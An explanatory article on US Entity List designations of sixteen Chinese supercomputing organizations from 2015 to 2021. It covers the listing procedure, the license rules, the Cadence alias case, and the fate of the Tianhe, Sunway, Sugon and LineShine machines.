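# US Entity List designations of Chinese supercomputing organizations, 2015 to 2021

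## How an Entity List designation works, and who builds China's supercomputers

The Entity List is a public register of foreign companies, research institutes, government bodies and individuals. Sending them specified goods, software or technology requires a license from the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, maintains the list under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of products with both civil and military uses. Between 2015 and 2021, BIS added sixteen Chinese organizations involved in supercomputing: four in February 2015, five in June 2019 and seven in April 2021. Some build supercomputers, some design the processors, and some are public computing centers that run the machines.

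The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, according to its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). BIS (2008) later added a broader test to the regulations, covering activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. All sixteen supercomputing organizations were listed under this test.

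### One listing from start to finish

The End-User Review Committee (ERC) makes Entity List decisions, such as the February 2015 listing of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the Chinese military university that developed the Tianhe computers. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes representatives of the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member department can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days of the chair circulating the proposal, unless all members agree to wait.

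Section 744.11(b) of the regulations requires the committee to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that an organization has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US interests. This is well short of proof. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities* even allows for risks outside an organization's control, for example when its government keeps blocking US inspectors from checking where goods ended up. An organization can also be listed without having broken US export rules or handled an American product. American products were part of the finding in NUDT's case, however. In the bureau's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), the committee cited US processors and boards in two Tianhe machines that it believed were used for nuclear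 explosive work.

Organizations are easier to add to the list than to remove, because adding one takes a majority vote, while removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. If all five departments take part, three can add an organization and any one can block its removal. A department that loses a vote can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board and finally to the President, so a single objector does not have an absolute veto.

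US agencies normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they make it final. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) skips that step for listings. In 2015 it relied on an exemption for military and foreign affairs functions. It also said that advance warning would let the targets stock up on US goods or set up new aliases and addresses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 has since exempted such rules outright, and BIS invoked that exemption in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) and *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021). NUDT's listing took effect on February 18, 2015, the day it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

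Each of the three rules contained a savings clause for goods in transit. A shipment already aboard a carrier, on its way to a port of export under an actual order, could proceed under the earlier rules. Goods still in a warehouse did not qualify, even under a signed contract.

A listed organization can petition for removal by writing to the committee's chair, in English, with reasons and supporting documents. BIS first conducts its own review, which can lengthen the wait, and the committee then has 30 days from when it receives the request. The restrictions stay in force throughout, and the petitioner has no further administrative appeal under the export regulations. The 2015 rule includes a successful case. In December 2013, BIS had listed a German name, SATCO GmbH, as part of a procurement ring, and an unrelated company with the same name complained of the damage. The committee removed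 the entry after finding that no such firm legally existed in Bremen, the listed city, and that it had no evidence of the ring using the name since. BIS said national security kept it from publishing the detailed information behind that decision, some of which can be classified, so outsiders usually have only a few printed sentences from which to judge the committee's reasoning.

The procedure is still in use. Koren and Spicher (2026) found in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* that BIS made additions every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, then made none between October 2025 and late June 2026. In November 2026 it listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six others in Southeast Asia over the risk that advanced chips would be diverted. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) describes the same committee and a presumption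 that BIS will deny licenses.

### What a listing means for a seller

For all sixteen organizations, BIS required a license for every item subject to the EAR. It also withdrew the license exceptions, which are standing permissions that let exporters ship qualifying goods without applying. The requirement therefore covers far more than advanced chips. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive products, and everything else under its jurisdiction is classified as EAR99. A seller needs a license to send NUDT even an American-made desk lamp, which would ordinarily be EAR99 and go to a buyer in China without one.

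The rule applies whether the listed organization is the purchaser, a forwarding agent, the recipient or the final user. It covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single country. Violations can bring civil or criminal penalties.

BIS reviews each license application under the policy listed beside the organization's name. Under case-by-case review, it weighs the particular product, user and purpose, with no stated leaning toward approval or denial. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses the license unless the applicant shows why the sale should be an exception. A license is still legally possible, but a seller has little reason to plan on getting one. The 2015 rule set case-by-case review for NUDT and three Chinese supercomputing centers, and a presumption of denial for seven people and firms in Pakistan and the United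 Arab Emirates. All twelve Chinese organizations added in 2019 and 2021 got the presumption of denial. The 2019 rule also changed NUDT's entry to a presumption of denial, although the rule's explanatory text mentions only a new alias and four new addresses.

A listing does not freeze an organization's assets, forbid Americans to buy from it or, by itself, ban bank transfers to it. Joint research is allowed if it is what the regulations call fundamental research, meaning work whose results the researchers are free to publish. Sending controlled equipment or data to a listed partner can still require a license. BIS nonetheless advises companies to treat any dealing with a listed organization as a warning sign.

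Related companies are a larger gap in the restrictions. BIS says the restrictions do not automatically apply to a listed organization's legally separate subsidiaries, parents or sister companies, unless one of them is acting as a front. The processor designer Phytium is an example. According to a Washington Post report republished by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021), Phytium began in August 2014 as a joint venture of a state electronics group, the Tianjin city government and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, a laboratory run by NUDT. BIS listed NUDT and the Tianjin center six months later but did not list Phytium until 2021.

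In September 2025, BIS tried to close this gap with a rule extending restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organizations. Koren and Spicher report an estimate that the rule covered 20,000 additional companies in China alone. BIS suspended the rule that November, after a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027.

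### Which products are "subject to the EAR"

A listing restricts only products over which the United States claims jurisdiction. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, these include anything physically in the United States and anything of US origin, wherever it is. A US-made processor in a Singapore warehouse is therefore subject to the regulations.

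Foreign-made goods can fall under the EAR because of their US content. For China, the general threshold is 25 percent of the product's value in controlled US components or bundled software. A $10,000 server made in Malaysia would be covered if it contained $3,000 of controlled US parts, but not if it contained $2,000. The threshold drops to 10 percent for the most restricted destinations, such as Iran and Cuba. For a group of destinations that includes China, there is no minimum share if a foreign-made computer exceeds a set performance level and contains certain controlled US semiconductors, so a single such chip can be enough.

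The remaining route, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how a product was made. A foreign product can fall under US jurisdiction if it, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, comes directly from specified US technology or software. Essential equipment includes testing equipment. Each of the rule's several versions also specifies which products, destinations or users it covers, so American tools in a foreign factory do not by themselves bring everything the factory makes under the EAR.

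Suppose a listed Chinese company designs a server processor in Tianjin and a contract manufacturer makes it in Taiwan. The finished chip is outside the United States, is not of US origin, and may contain no US components, even if the factory depends on American machines. Before 2022, the only remaining basis for US control was the general foreign direct product rule, which in the 2019 regulations extended only to "certain commodities" from plants built on US technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019). Among other conditions, the product itself had to be under national security controls, which ordinary server processors usually were not. In that case, a license requirement for "all items subject to the EAR" did not cover the chip, and it could go from Taiwan to the listed company without a US license.

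Phytium was in roughly this position. It designed its processors in China, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made them near Taipei. Caixin's *U.S. Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Trade Blacklist* (2021) cites a person familiar with the matter who told Bloomberg that the listing would not stop Phytium from using TSMC. BIS had restricted Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, more tightly by writing a special foreign direct product rule for it. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney concluded at the time that the effect of the 2021 listings would largely depend on how much the seven organizations' chip supply relied on US technology.

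Phytium was still exposed at the design stage. Chinese chip designers relied heavily on software from the US companies Synopsys and Cadence, and supplying US software to a listed company does require a license. TSMC, the foundry, was also more cautious than the law seemed to require. Within about a week it had suspended new orders from Phytium, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted by Feng and Pan in the South China Morning Post. A listing can apparently deter suppliers it does not legally bind, though a government can hardly rely on that. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) widened the range of foreign-made products that need a license when supplied to 28 listed Chinese organizations.

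### The computers and their builders

A supercomputer links thousands of processors to work on one problem together. Engineers measure its speed in floating-point operations per second, or flops. These operations are additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. A petaflop is a million billion operations per second. An exaflop is a thousand petaflops, and an exascale machine reaches at least that speed.

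The usual measure of a supercomputer's speed is Linpack, a test in which the computer solves a large, dense system of linear equations. Solving n equations in n unknowns takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the speed. Ten million equations need roughly 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations, which take nearly eight days at one petaflop and about eleven minutes at one exaflop. The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest machines by their Linpack results every June and November. Owners submit results voluntarily, so a country can have a very fast computer that never appears on the list. Linpack results can also overstate how fast some designs run scientific programs, because many of these programs spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic.

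Weapons designers want such machines to replace experiments. A state that no longer carries out nuclear test explosions can model how a warhead's materials compress, heat and react, and check the model against old test data. Supercomputers serve the same purpose in aerodynamics. Designing a hypersonic missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, means analyzing hundreds or thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag. Iain Boyd, an aerospace specialist at the University of Colorado Boulder, said that without supercomputers this "could take a decade". The China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a military-run complex that has been on the Entity List since 1999, unveiled a petascale machine for aerodynamic design in 2016, and its scientists later published calculations done on Phytium chips. The papers do not discuss hypersonic weapons. The same kind of computer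 also forecasts weather and helps design airliners, so it is hard to tell from the hardware what a machine is used for.

Codebreaking is another military use of supercomputers, but a more limited one. Many processors can try different keys in parallel, but at a billion billion guesses per second, trying every 128-bit key would still take about ten trillion years. Fast machines do help against short keys, weak passwords and flawed ciphers. Linpack scores are a poor guide to codebreaking performance, which depends mostly on whole-number and logical operations.

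BIS named three organizations in 2019 as the leaders of China's exascale effort: NUDT, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology and Sugon.

| Developer | Type of organization | Computers | Processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDT | Military university in Changsha | Tianhe-1A, Tianhe-2, Tianhe-3 | US processors in the original Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2; Phytium chips reported for Tianhe-3 in 2021 |
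| Wuxi Jiangnan institute | Computing institute owned by a research arm of the Chinese military | Sunway line, including Sunway TaihuLight | Chinese-designed Sunway chips, also written ShenWei |
| Sugon | Computer manufacturer, formerly called Dawning | Nebulae and other Dawning and Sugon systems | US processors, later also chips from Hygon |

Hygon makes x86 processors, the type that runs most PCs and servers, using technology from the US company AMD. The 2019 rule spells the parent company "Higon" and identifies Sugon as its majority owner. The Sunway line had its own chip designers, including the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center, whose aliases on the Entity List include Shenwei Micro. National supercomputing centers in cities such as Tianjin, Guangzhou, Wuxi and Shenzhen house many of the finished machines.

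## The three rules of 2015, 2019 and 2021: who was listed and on what grounds

BIS justified its supercomputing listings differently in each rule. In 2015 it linked four organizations to two named computers and a single weapons use. In 2019 it mainly cited the organizations' customers and owners, and in 2021 it gave one general sentence of justification for all seven organizations.

| Effective date | Organizations added | Stated ground | License review policy |
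|---|---|---|---|
| February 18, 2015 | NUDT; national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, built with US parts and "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities" | Case by case |
| June 24, 2019 | Sugon; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Leading roles in exascale computing; Sugon's acknowledged military customers; the institute's military owner and mission | Presumption of denial |
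| June 24, 2019 | Higon; Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit; Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology | Significant risk of involvement, because of ownership links to Sugon | Presumption of denial |
| April 8, 2021 | Phytium; Sunway Microelectronics; Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center; national supercomputing centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | Support for China's military actors, military modernization "and/or" weapons of mass destruction programs | Presumption of denial |

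### 2015: the Tianhe computers

In the 2015 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security took the phrase "nuclear explosive activities" from section 744.2(a) of the EAR, where it covers research on nuclear explosive devices and their design, manufacture and testing. Section 744.2 is an end-use control, meaning that an exporter who knows a product will be used in such work needs a license, whoever the buyer is. The committee used the definition to explain why it was listing four particular buyers.

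The United States complained that US parts were helping China simulate nuclear warheads. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes China as one of five nuclear-weapon states, so such simulations would not by themselves reveal a secret weapons program.

BIS published very little about the nuclear work. It did not name a weapons laboratory, identify any program that had run on either machine or give dates. The only reason it gave for listing the three computing centers was that they housed the computers. The policy of reviewing license applications case by case was milder than the accusation might suggest, but it did not guarantee approval. The US government refused Intel a license to supply more processors for Tianhe-2.

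### 2019: customers, owners and a chain of companies

The 2019 rule focused on computers still in development, since nobody had yet publicly demonstrated an exascale machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the leading role of the two developers it added, Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan institute, in China's exascale effort, and gave a separate military ground for each.

BIS wrote that Sugon had "publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses and end users" for its computers, but gave no example and cited no document. It gave a more concrete ground for listing the Wuxi institute, which it said was owned by the 56th Research Institute of the General Staff of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, and had a mission to support military modernization. If BIS was right about the ownership, this is the firmest ground in any of the three rules, because it does not depend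 on knowing which programs a computer runs.

The committee found that the three chip firms posed "a significant risk of being or becoming involved" in activities contrary to US interests, and it based this finding on a chain of shareholdings. BIS did not claim that the firms had done any military work. Sugon owned a majority of Higon, which in turn owned a majority of Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit, which designs x86 chips for servers. Through a second joint venture, Higon also had a substantial share of Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology, which works on chip production. AMD was the American partner in the ventures. Listing Sugon alone would have left its legally separate chip suppliers free to keep receiving American technology, so BIS had a practical reason to name every company in the chain.

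Company filings contradict the first link in that chain. Hygon, which BIS calls Higon, described its ownership in a reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange before its public offering (海光信息, 2022). Sugon held between 32.10 and 36.44 percent of Hygon from 2019 to 2021. It had been the largest shareholder since December 2018, when it bought a further 10.92 percent from investors owned by the city of Chengdu. Sugon said publicly at the time that it was not seeking control, and it did not consolidate Hygon in its accounts. When BIS issued the rule in June 2019, Sugon had nominated one of Hygon's eight directors.

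Hygon had reasons to play down Sugon's influence. The exchange was asking whether Hygon truly had no controlling owner, and Chinese takeover rules treat command of more than 30 percent of the votes as one sign of control. Hygon also wanted to be seen as a neutral supplier, because it sold chips to Sugon's competitors, including Inspur and Lenovo.

The same filing shows ties beyond Sugon's own stake. A partnership controlled by a former Sugon executive owned about another 12 percent of Hygon in early 2022, and Sugon's president, Li Jun, had been one of its core investors when outside investors took it over in 2017. Sugon's controlling shareholder belonged to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the Academy's holding company had nominated three more of Hygon's eight directors in June 2019. Hygon denied that any of these parties acted together. Even if they had, they would not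 have had a majority of either the shares or the board, since the partnership and Sugon together held about 44.5 percent of the shares in early 2022, and the Academy's and Sugon's nominees filled four of the eight board seats in 2019.

On these figures, BIS was wrong to call Sugon the majority owner of Hygon, though Sugon was an important owner. The mistake probably did not affect the listing's legality, since section 744.11 requires no particular shareholding and a one-third stake could support a finding of risk. But it affects how far to trust the rest of the rule, because the shareholding is one of the rule's few claims that an outsider can check against a company's own records.

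In April 2026, Sugon's *Notice on the Change of Controlling Shareholder and Actual Controller* (中科曙光, 2026) disclosed that the Academy institute's holding in the company had fallen to 14.68 percent and that Sugon no longer had a controlling shareholder.

### NUDT's other names

The 2019 rule also dealt with evasion. Since its listing, NUDT had bought goods as "Hunan Guofang Keji University", using four unlisted addresses in the same district of Changsha as the listed one. "Guofang keji" is Chinese for "national defense science and technology", so the alias was little more than the university's Chinese name in Latin letters, and anyone who read Chinese would have recognized it. But a foreign seller checking an order against the English name on the list could easily have missed it. BIS did not identify the goods or the sellers, and it spelled the alias "Kei" in its explanation but "Keji" in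 the table that amended the regulations.

BIS gave no reason for moving NUDT to a presumption of denial, a change that appears only in that table. It did not change the entries for the Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin centers, so for a time NUDT, which built the Tianhe machines, faced a stricter licensing policy than the centers that ran them.

NUDT was meanwhile buying under an alias that BIS had not detected. *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes sales by Cadence, the American maker of chip-design software, to a customer called Central South CAD Center. Cadence admitted knowing that this was an alias for NUDT. Employees of its Chinese subsidiary installed equipment on the university's Changsha campus. In May 2015, three months after the listing, Cadence's head of sales in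 China told colleagues to use the alias in English and to write NUDT's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

Prosecutors counted at least 59 exports through September 2020. In its parallel civil settlement, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted 56 violations and valued the sales at about $45.3 million. The bureau added the Central South name to NUDT's entry only in 2022, judging from the list of changes in Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025).

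The Cadence case also produced some of the best public evidence about Phytium. In October 2020 Cadence let the Central South center transfer its contracts to Phytium. Some earlier contracts with the center had named Phytium as the contracting party but placed the work at NUDT, and some Cadence employees understood the two customers to be effectively the same entity. Cadence stopped supplying Phytium in early 2021 after an internal review. BIS listed Phytium that April.

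### 2021: seven organizations, one sentence

In the 2021 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that it was adding all seven organizations for procuring US-origin items for activities contrary to American interests. It described the seven as involved in activities that support China's military actors, its "destabilizing" military modernization "and/or" its programs for weapons of mass destruction, but identified no computer, customer or purchase. Read literally, "and/or" means that any one of those grounds is enough, so a reader can't tell which applied to each organization. For example, BIS may have had nuclear evidence against the Wuxi center and none against the Jinan center, or the reverse.

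The accompanying press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), goes a little further, describing all seven as involved in building supercomputers that such users operate. This description fits the chip designers better than the public computing centers, which mainly run supercomputers. In the same release, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gave the broader reasoning, calling supercomputing "vital for the development of many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons", with nuclear and hypersonic weapons as examples.

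Janes' *US adds Chinese supercomputing groups to its Entity List* described the listings as the Biden administration's first step against military-civil fusion, the Chinese strategy of using civilian companies and research for military purposes. Phytium fits that description. It presented itself as a commercial chipmaker, but a day before the listing took effect, Nakashima and Shih (2021) reported in the Washington Post article *China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology* that a supercomputer with Phytium chips was simulating heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, which was run by a PLA major general.

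The article is much more detailed than anything BIS published about the seven organizations, but it relies on public documents and on former US officials and Western analysts, many of whom spoke anonymously. According to the copy at the University of Colorado Boulder, the trade was "not illegal", and the same chips could go into a commercial data center. BIS did not cite the article. It gives a plausible account of what the committee may have had in mind for one of the seven organizations, but it offers no support for listing others, such as the computing center in Zhengzhou.

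### How much of the case the public can check

The public evidence is better for hypersonic weapons than for nuclear ones. Chen reported in *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons* that Ye Youda, a scientist at the state aerodynamics laboratory in Mianyang, had complained in the Chinese Science Bulletin that the hypersonic project was short of computing power. Ye said its computer ran at a tenth of the speed of its American counterpart. The South China Morning Post later described a paper in the Chinese Journal of Aeronautics whose researchers had used an American company's software to simulate a hypersonic missile. Both reports show that Chinese weapons researchers do this kind of computing. They are weaker evidence about any one of the sixteen organizations, because a hypersonic project can use its own computer or rent time on someone else's.

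The published record contains little to support the first accusation, nuclear simulation, beyond the committee's belief. That belief is reasonable because Tianhe-2 was powerful enough for such work and a military university had built it, but neither fact shows that anyone ran a weapons code on the machine. In its plea, Cadence admitted selling to NUDT under a false name, but it did not have to admit anything about what the Tianhe computers did. The committee may hold much stronger evidence. It presumably draws on classified and law-enforcement sources when it adds organizations, as it does when it removes them, and section 744.11 does not require it to publish its facts.

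The grounds for listing also widened. In 2015 BIS cited only nuclear explosive activities. When it described that decision in the 2019 rule, it said NUDT's machines supported "nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities", and in 2025 federal prosecutors gave the same broader reason for the original listing. By 2021 support for military modernization was sufficient grounds on its own. BIS said in 2015 that the listings would help it prevent violations of the export regulations, but in 2019 it spoke of preventing activities contrary to national security and foreign policy, whether or not they broke an export rule.

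Broader grounds for listing make it harder to separate these organizations from ordinary scientific computing. Caixin described five of the seven organizations listed in 2021 as nonprofit public research institutions, including the Shanghai chip design center. BIS's table gives a room in Zhengzhou University's Institute of Drug Research as one of the Zhengzhou center's addresses, and "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" as another name for the Shenzhen center. The Guangzhou center, listed in 2015, has its address at Sun Yat-sen University. Phytium also had a large civilian business. Caixin reported that it delivered 1.5 million processors in 2020, up from 200,000 in 2019, and that about 80 percent went to government clients as local authorities built systems for public services and city management.

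None of this rules out military use. A shared center can run both drug studies and missile calculations, and new processors would speed up both. This is the strongest argument for the American approach. Case-by-case review can distinguish between buyers or between products, but once a processor is in a shared machine, a license condition limiting it to weather forecasting is very hard to enforce. But the same argument applies to nearly every large computer in China. If general usefulness to the military is enough for a listing, the committee needs a further reason to list Zhengzhou and leave out another university's machine room, and it published none in 2021.

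Raimondo answered that supercomputers matter so much to modern weapons that the department would use "the full extent of its authorities" to keep US technology out of China's military modernization. That is a reason to control the technology, but it does not show how much of a given center's work is military, and the regulations do not require the committee to specify this.

The Chinese foreign ministry condemned the 2021 listings as an abuse of state power against Chinese technology companies. The embassy in Washington had not replied when the first news reports appeared, according to Cyprus Mail's *US adds Chinese supercomputing entities to economic blacklist* (2021). Phytium told Caixin it was assessing the impact and would issue a statement. Li Jun of Sugon discussed the 2019 listing in December 2025, on a call with investors about the collapse of a planned merger with Hygon. According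 to the record of that call, *投资者关系活动记录表* (2025), Li said Sugon had depended to some extent on foreign technology when BIS listed it, and had then spent six hard years reducing that dependence. NUDT and Phytium did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the Cadence case in July 2025.

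## What happened to the Tianhe, Sunway and Sugon computers

The restrictions affected the three lines of computers differently. Tianhe lost access to the Intel chips that its next upgrade depended on, while Sunway already had a Chinese processor. Sugon had planned its largest machine around chips based on AMD technology. In 2026 China again had the world's top-ranked supercomputer, LineShine, but it belonged to neither the Tianhe nor the Sunway line.

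### Tianhe after the loss of Intel

Tianhe-2 took first place on the TOP500 in June 2013 with a Linpack speed of 33.9 petaflops. It combined ordinary Intel Xeon processors with Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators, added chips that do most of the arithmetic. NUDT planned to replace the accelerators with a newer Xeon Phi called Knights Landing. Electronics360 reported that observers had expected the machine to reach a peak performance of up to 110 petaflops in 2015. Peak performance is a theoretical maximum that real programs do not reach.

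Intel's supply stopped before BIS listed NUDT. In August 2014, six months before the listing, the Commerce Department told Intel it needed a license to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain supercomputer projects of the Chinese computer maker Inspur. Intel applied and the department refused, according to the company's statement in The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015). The listing then widened the license requirement from particular Intel chips to everything subject to the EAR.

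NUDT turned to its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, which it adapted from digital signal processors, a type of chip common in radar. Each Matrix-2000 has 128 cores, and each core completes 16 operations per clock cycle at 1.2 GHz, for a total of about 2.46 teraflops (a teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop). The Xeon Phi it replaced reached 1.0 teraflop, according to *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, 2017), and Knights Landing reached about 3.

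Yutong Lu, then director of the Guangzhou center, presented the design in Frankfurt in mid-2015, and the team hoped to install it by 2016. The upgrade was only a quarter complete in September 2017, according to an HPCwire (2017) report that drew on an account by Jack Dongarra, a University of Tennessee computer scientist and co-founder of the TOP500. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, reached 61.4 petaflops on Linpack and ranked fourth on the June 2018 TOP500 list (Strohmaier, 2018).

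Tianhe-2A still depended on Intel for its 35,584 host processors, the ordinary chips that direct the accelerators. The upgrade added 1,792 nodes with two Xeons each, so NUDT needed 3,584 more Xeons, which it may have bought before the restrictions. But the Matrix-2000 accelerators provided about 92 percent of the peak performance. NUDT told Dongarra that a Chinese factory had made them and asked that the manufacturing process not be disclosed.

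TSMC stopped taking new orders from Phytium, the chip designer linked to Tianhe-3. An unnamed source told Feng and Pan that TSMC still intended to complete orders placed before the April 2021 listing. Phytium bought the chips through a design firm, Alchip, whose chief financial officer said Phytium had signed an agreement that its products were not for military use, according to Wccftech's *U.S. Sanctions Chinese Supercomputer Firm*. The remaining orders may have given Phytium a reserve of chips, but it still needed a factory to make the next generation.

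Outsiders know Tianhe-3 mainly from papers submitted for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (2026). Such papers describe programs that ran on a machine, so they are good evidence that it works but a poor substitute for a Linpack score. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*, from the trade publication The Next Platform, cites an unnamed authority who confirmed an exascale Linpack run on Tianhe-3. The TOP500 organizers had received no such result when Dongarra spoke to the South China Morning Post for *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* (2022).

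### Sunway's earlier start

Sunway TaihuLight took first place in June 2016 with 93 petaflops, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2. This was 16 months after the first supercomputing listings and three years before BIS listed any Sunway organization. TaihuLight ran on 40,960 Chinese-designed ShenWei processors, each with 260 cores and a peak speed of just over 3 teraflops.

TaihuLight's processor was not a response to the 2015 listing. An older 16-core ShenWei chip had powered Sunway BlueLight, a 796-teraflop machine installed at the Jinan center in 2011. Feldman (2016) judged in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* that the embargo "probably didn't impact" TaihuLight's timetable, because the machine was already due to use the new processor.

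TaihuLight used 15.3 megawatts of power, less than the 17.8 used by the Intel-based Tianhe-2. But its designers had economized on memory, giving each node only 32 gigabytes of an older type. On HPCG, a test closer to scientific programs that spend much of their time moving data, TaihuLight reached just 0.3 percent of its peak performance.

Its successor, OceanLight, also became known through research papers. A team from Wuxi, Tsinghua University and a Shanghai quantum research center reported simulating a quantum circuit from Google's Sycamore processor and cutting the sampling time to 304 seconds, from an earlier estimate of 10,000 years on conventional computers. OceanLight has never appeared on the TOP500 either. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) counted five publicly verified exascale computers worldwide, and neither OceanLight nor Tianhe-3 was among them.

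### Sugon and the AMD technology

Sugon relied on its American partner, AMD, in working toward an exascale computer. Fudzilla reported in 2017 that China was funding a third pre-exascale machine that used server processor technology licensed from AMD. Chinese state media reported in 2018 that Sugon had finished a prototype and that an exascale machine was planned for the Shenzhen center, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country*.

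The June 2019 listing restricted further transfers of AMD technology to Hygon, but Hygon kept the designs it already had. Sugon's installed computers also remained in place, and in November 2019 Sugon was still the second-largest vendor on the TOP500, with 71 systems (TOP500, 2019).

Hygon returned to the TOP500 in November 2026, after eight years without a new entry. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) reports that Hygon's 56-core C86 7493 processor runs a computer belonging to the state telecoms company China Telecom. The machine also has accelerators from MetaX, a Chinese chipmaker. Hygon therefore continued to supply server processors after losing its American partner, though the core count does not show how much of AMD's original design remains in them. Sugon has never entered an exascale computer in the TOP500.

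### China's withdrawal from the TOP500

Published accounts disagree about when China stopped submitting its fastest machines to the TOP500 list. insideHPC (2025) gives 2017, and Cozma (2026), in *TOP500 at ISC’26*, implies the same year by calling LineShine the first Chinese submission in nine years. Tom's Hardware gives around 2021, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) gives 2023. The 2017 date conflicts with the upgraded Tianhe-2A's entry in 2018, and may reflect confusion with the last year in which a Chinese machine led the list.

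The later dates make sense if China withdrew in stages. In June 2019 Chinese decision makers withheld the newest Sugon machines to avoid inflaming trade tensions, according to unnamed sources in South China Morning Post's *China ‘has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’*. BIS still listed Sugon within days of the ranking. China then did not submit OceanLight or Tianhe-3 in 2021. By 2022 a Chinese scientist had described submissions as "halted indefinitely" in South China Morning Post's *China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. Reuters' date of 2023 may refer to the last ordinary Chinese systems rather than the fastest ones.

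The best-supported explanation for the exascale machines' absence from the TOP500 is that China fears further US restrictions. Dongarra told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese colleagues said they were not permitted to submit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. In an interview with Ling, Dongarra speculated that holding first place might provoke the United States into cutting off more technology. China's own Top 100 list also omits the exascale machines, which suggests that China is keeping them secret rather than objecting to the TOP500 itself.

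Meng and Chen's *What you need to know about the Chinese supercomputer firms* reported 219 Chinese systems on the TOP500 list in June 2019. The number fell to 173 in November 2021 and 18 in November 2026. This fall is weak evidence of a decline in Chinese computing. Old machines drop off the list as the entry threshold rises, and 东方财富网's *TOP500新增28套超算* found only one new Chinese system, the China Telecom computer, in the November 2026 edition.

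### LineShine

In June 2026 the Shenzhen center entered LineShine, which took first place at 2.198 exaflops. El Capitan, which the US government uses for nuclear weapons work, fell to second with 1.809 exaflops. Both kept their places in November. BIS had listed the Shenzhen center in 2021, under an entry that also includes the name Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, which is credited as LineShine's builder.

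LineShine has no graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in the other four exascale machines on the list. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) explains how its designers managed without them. Each LX2 processor has 304 cores, each with a unit for multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a Linpack run. The processor also has 32 gigabytes of very fast memory in the same package, backed by 256 gigabytes of slower memory. The Linpack run used 22,680 nodes, each with two processors.

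The published figures for that run are consistent. Dongarra gives the problem size as 37,647,359 equations, and Lockwood, in technical notes on the machine, gives the running time as 16,181 seconds. Solving that many equations takes about 3.56 × 10²² operations, a rate of 2.198 exaflops over that time.

| Computer | TOP500 list | Main processors | Linpack speed (petaflops) | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
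| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | Intel Xeon and Xeon Phi | 33.9 | 1.9 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | ShenWei | 93.0 | 6.0 |
| Tianhe-2A | June 2018 | Intel Xeon and Matrix-2000 | 61.4 | 3.3 |
| LineShine | June 2026 | LX2 | 2,198 | 52.1 |
| El Capitan | June 2026 | AMD | 1,809 | 60.9 |

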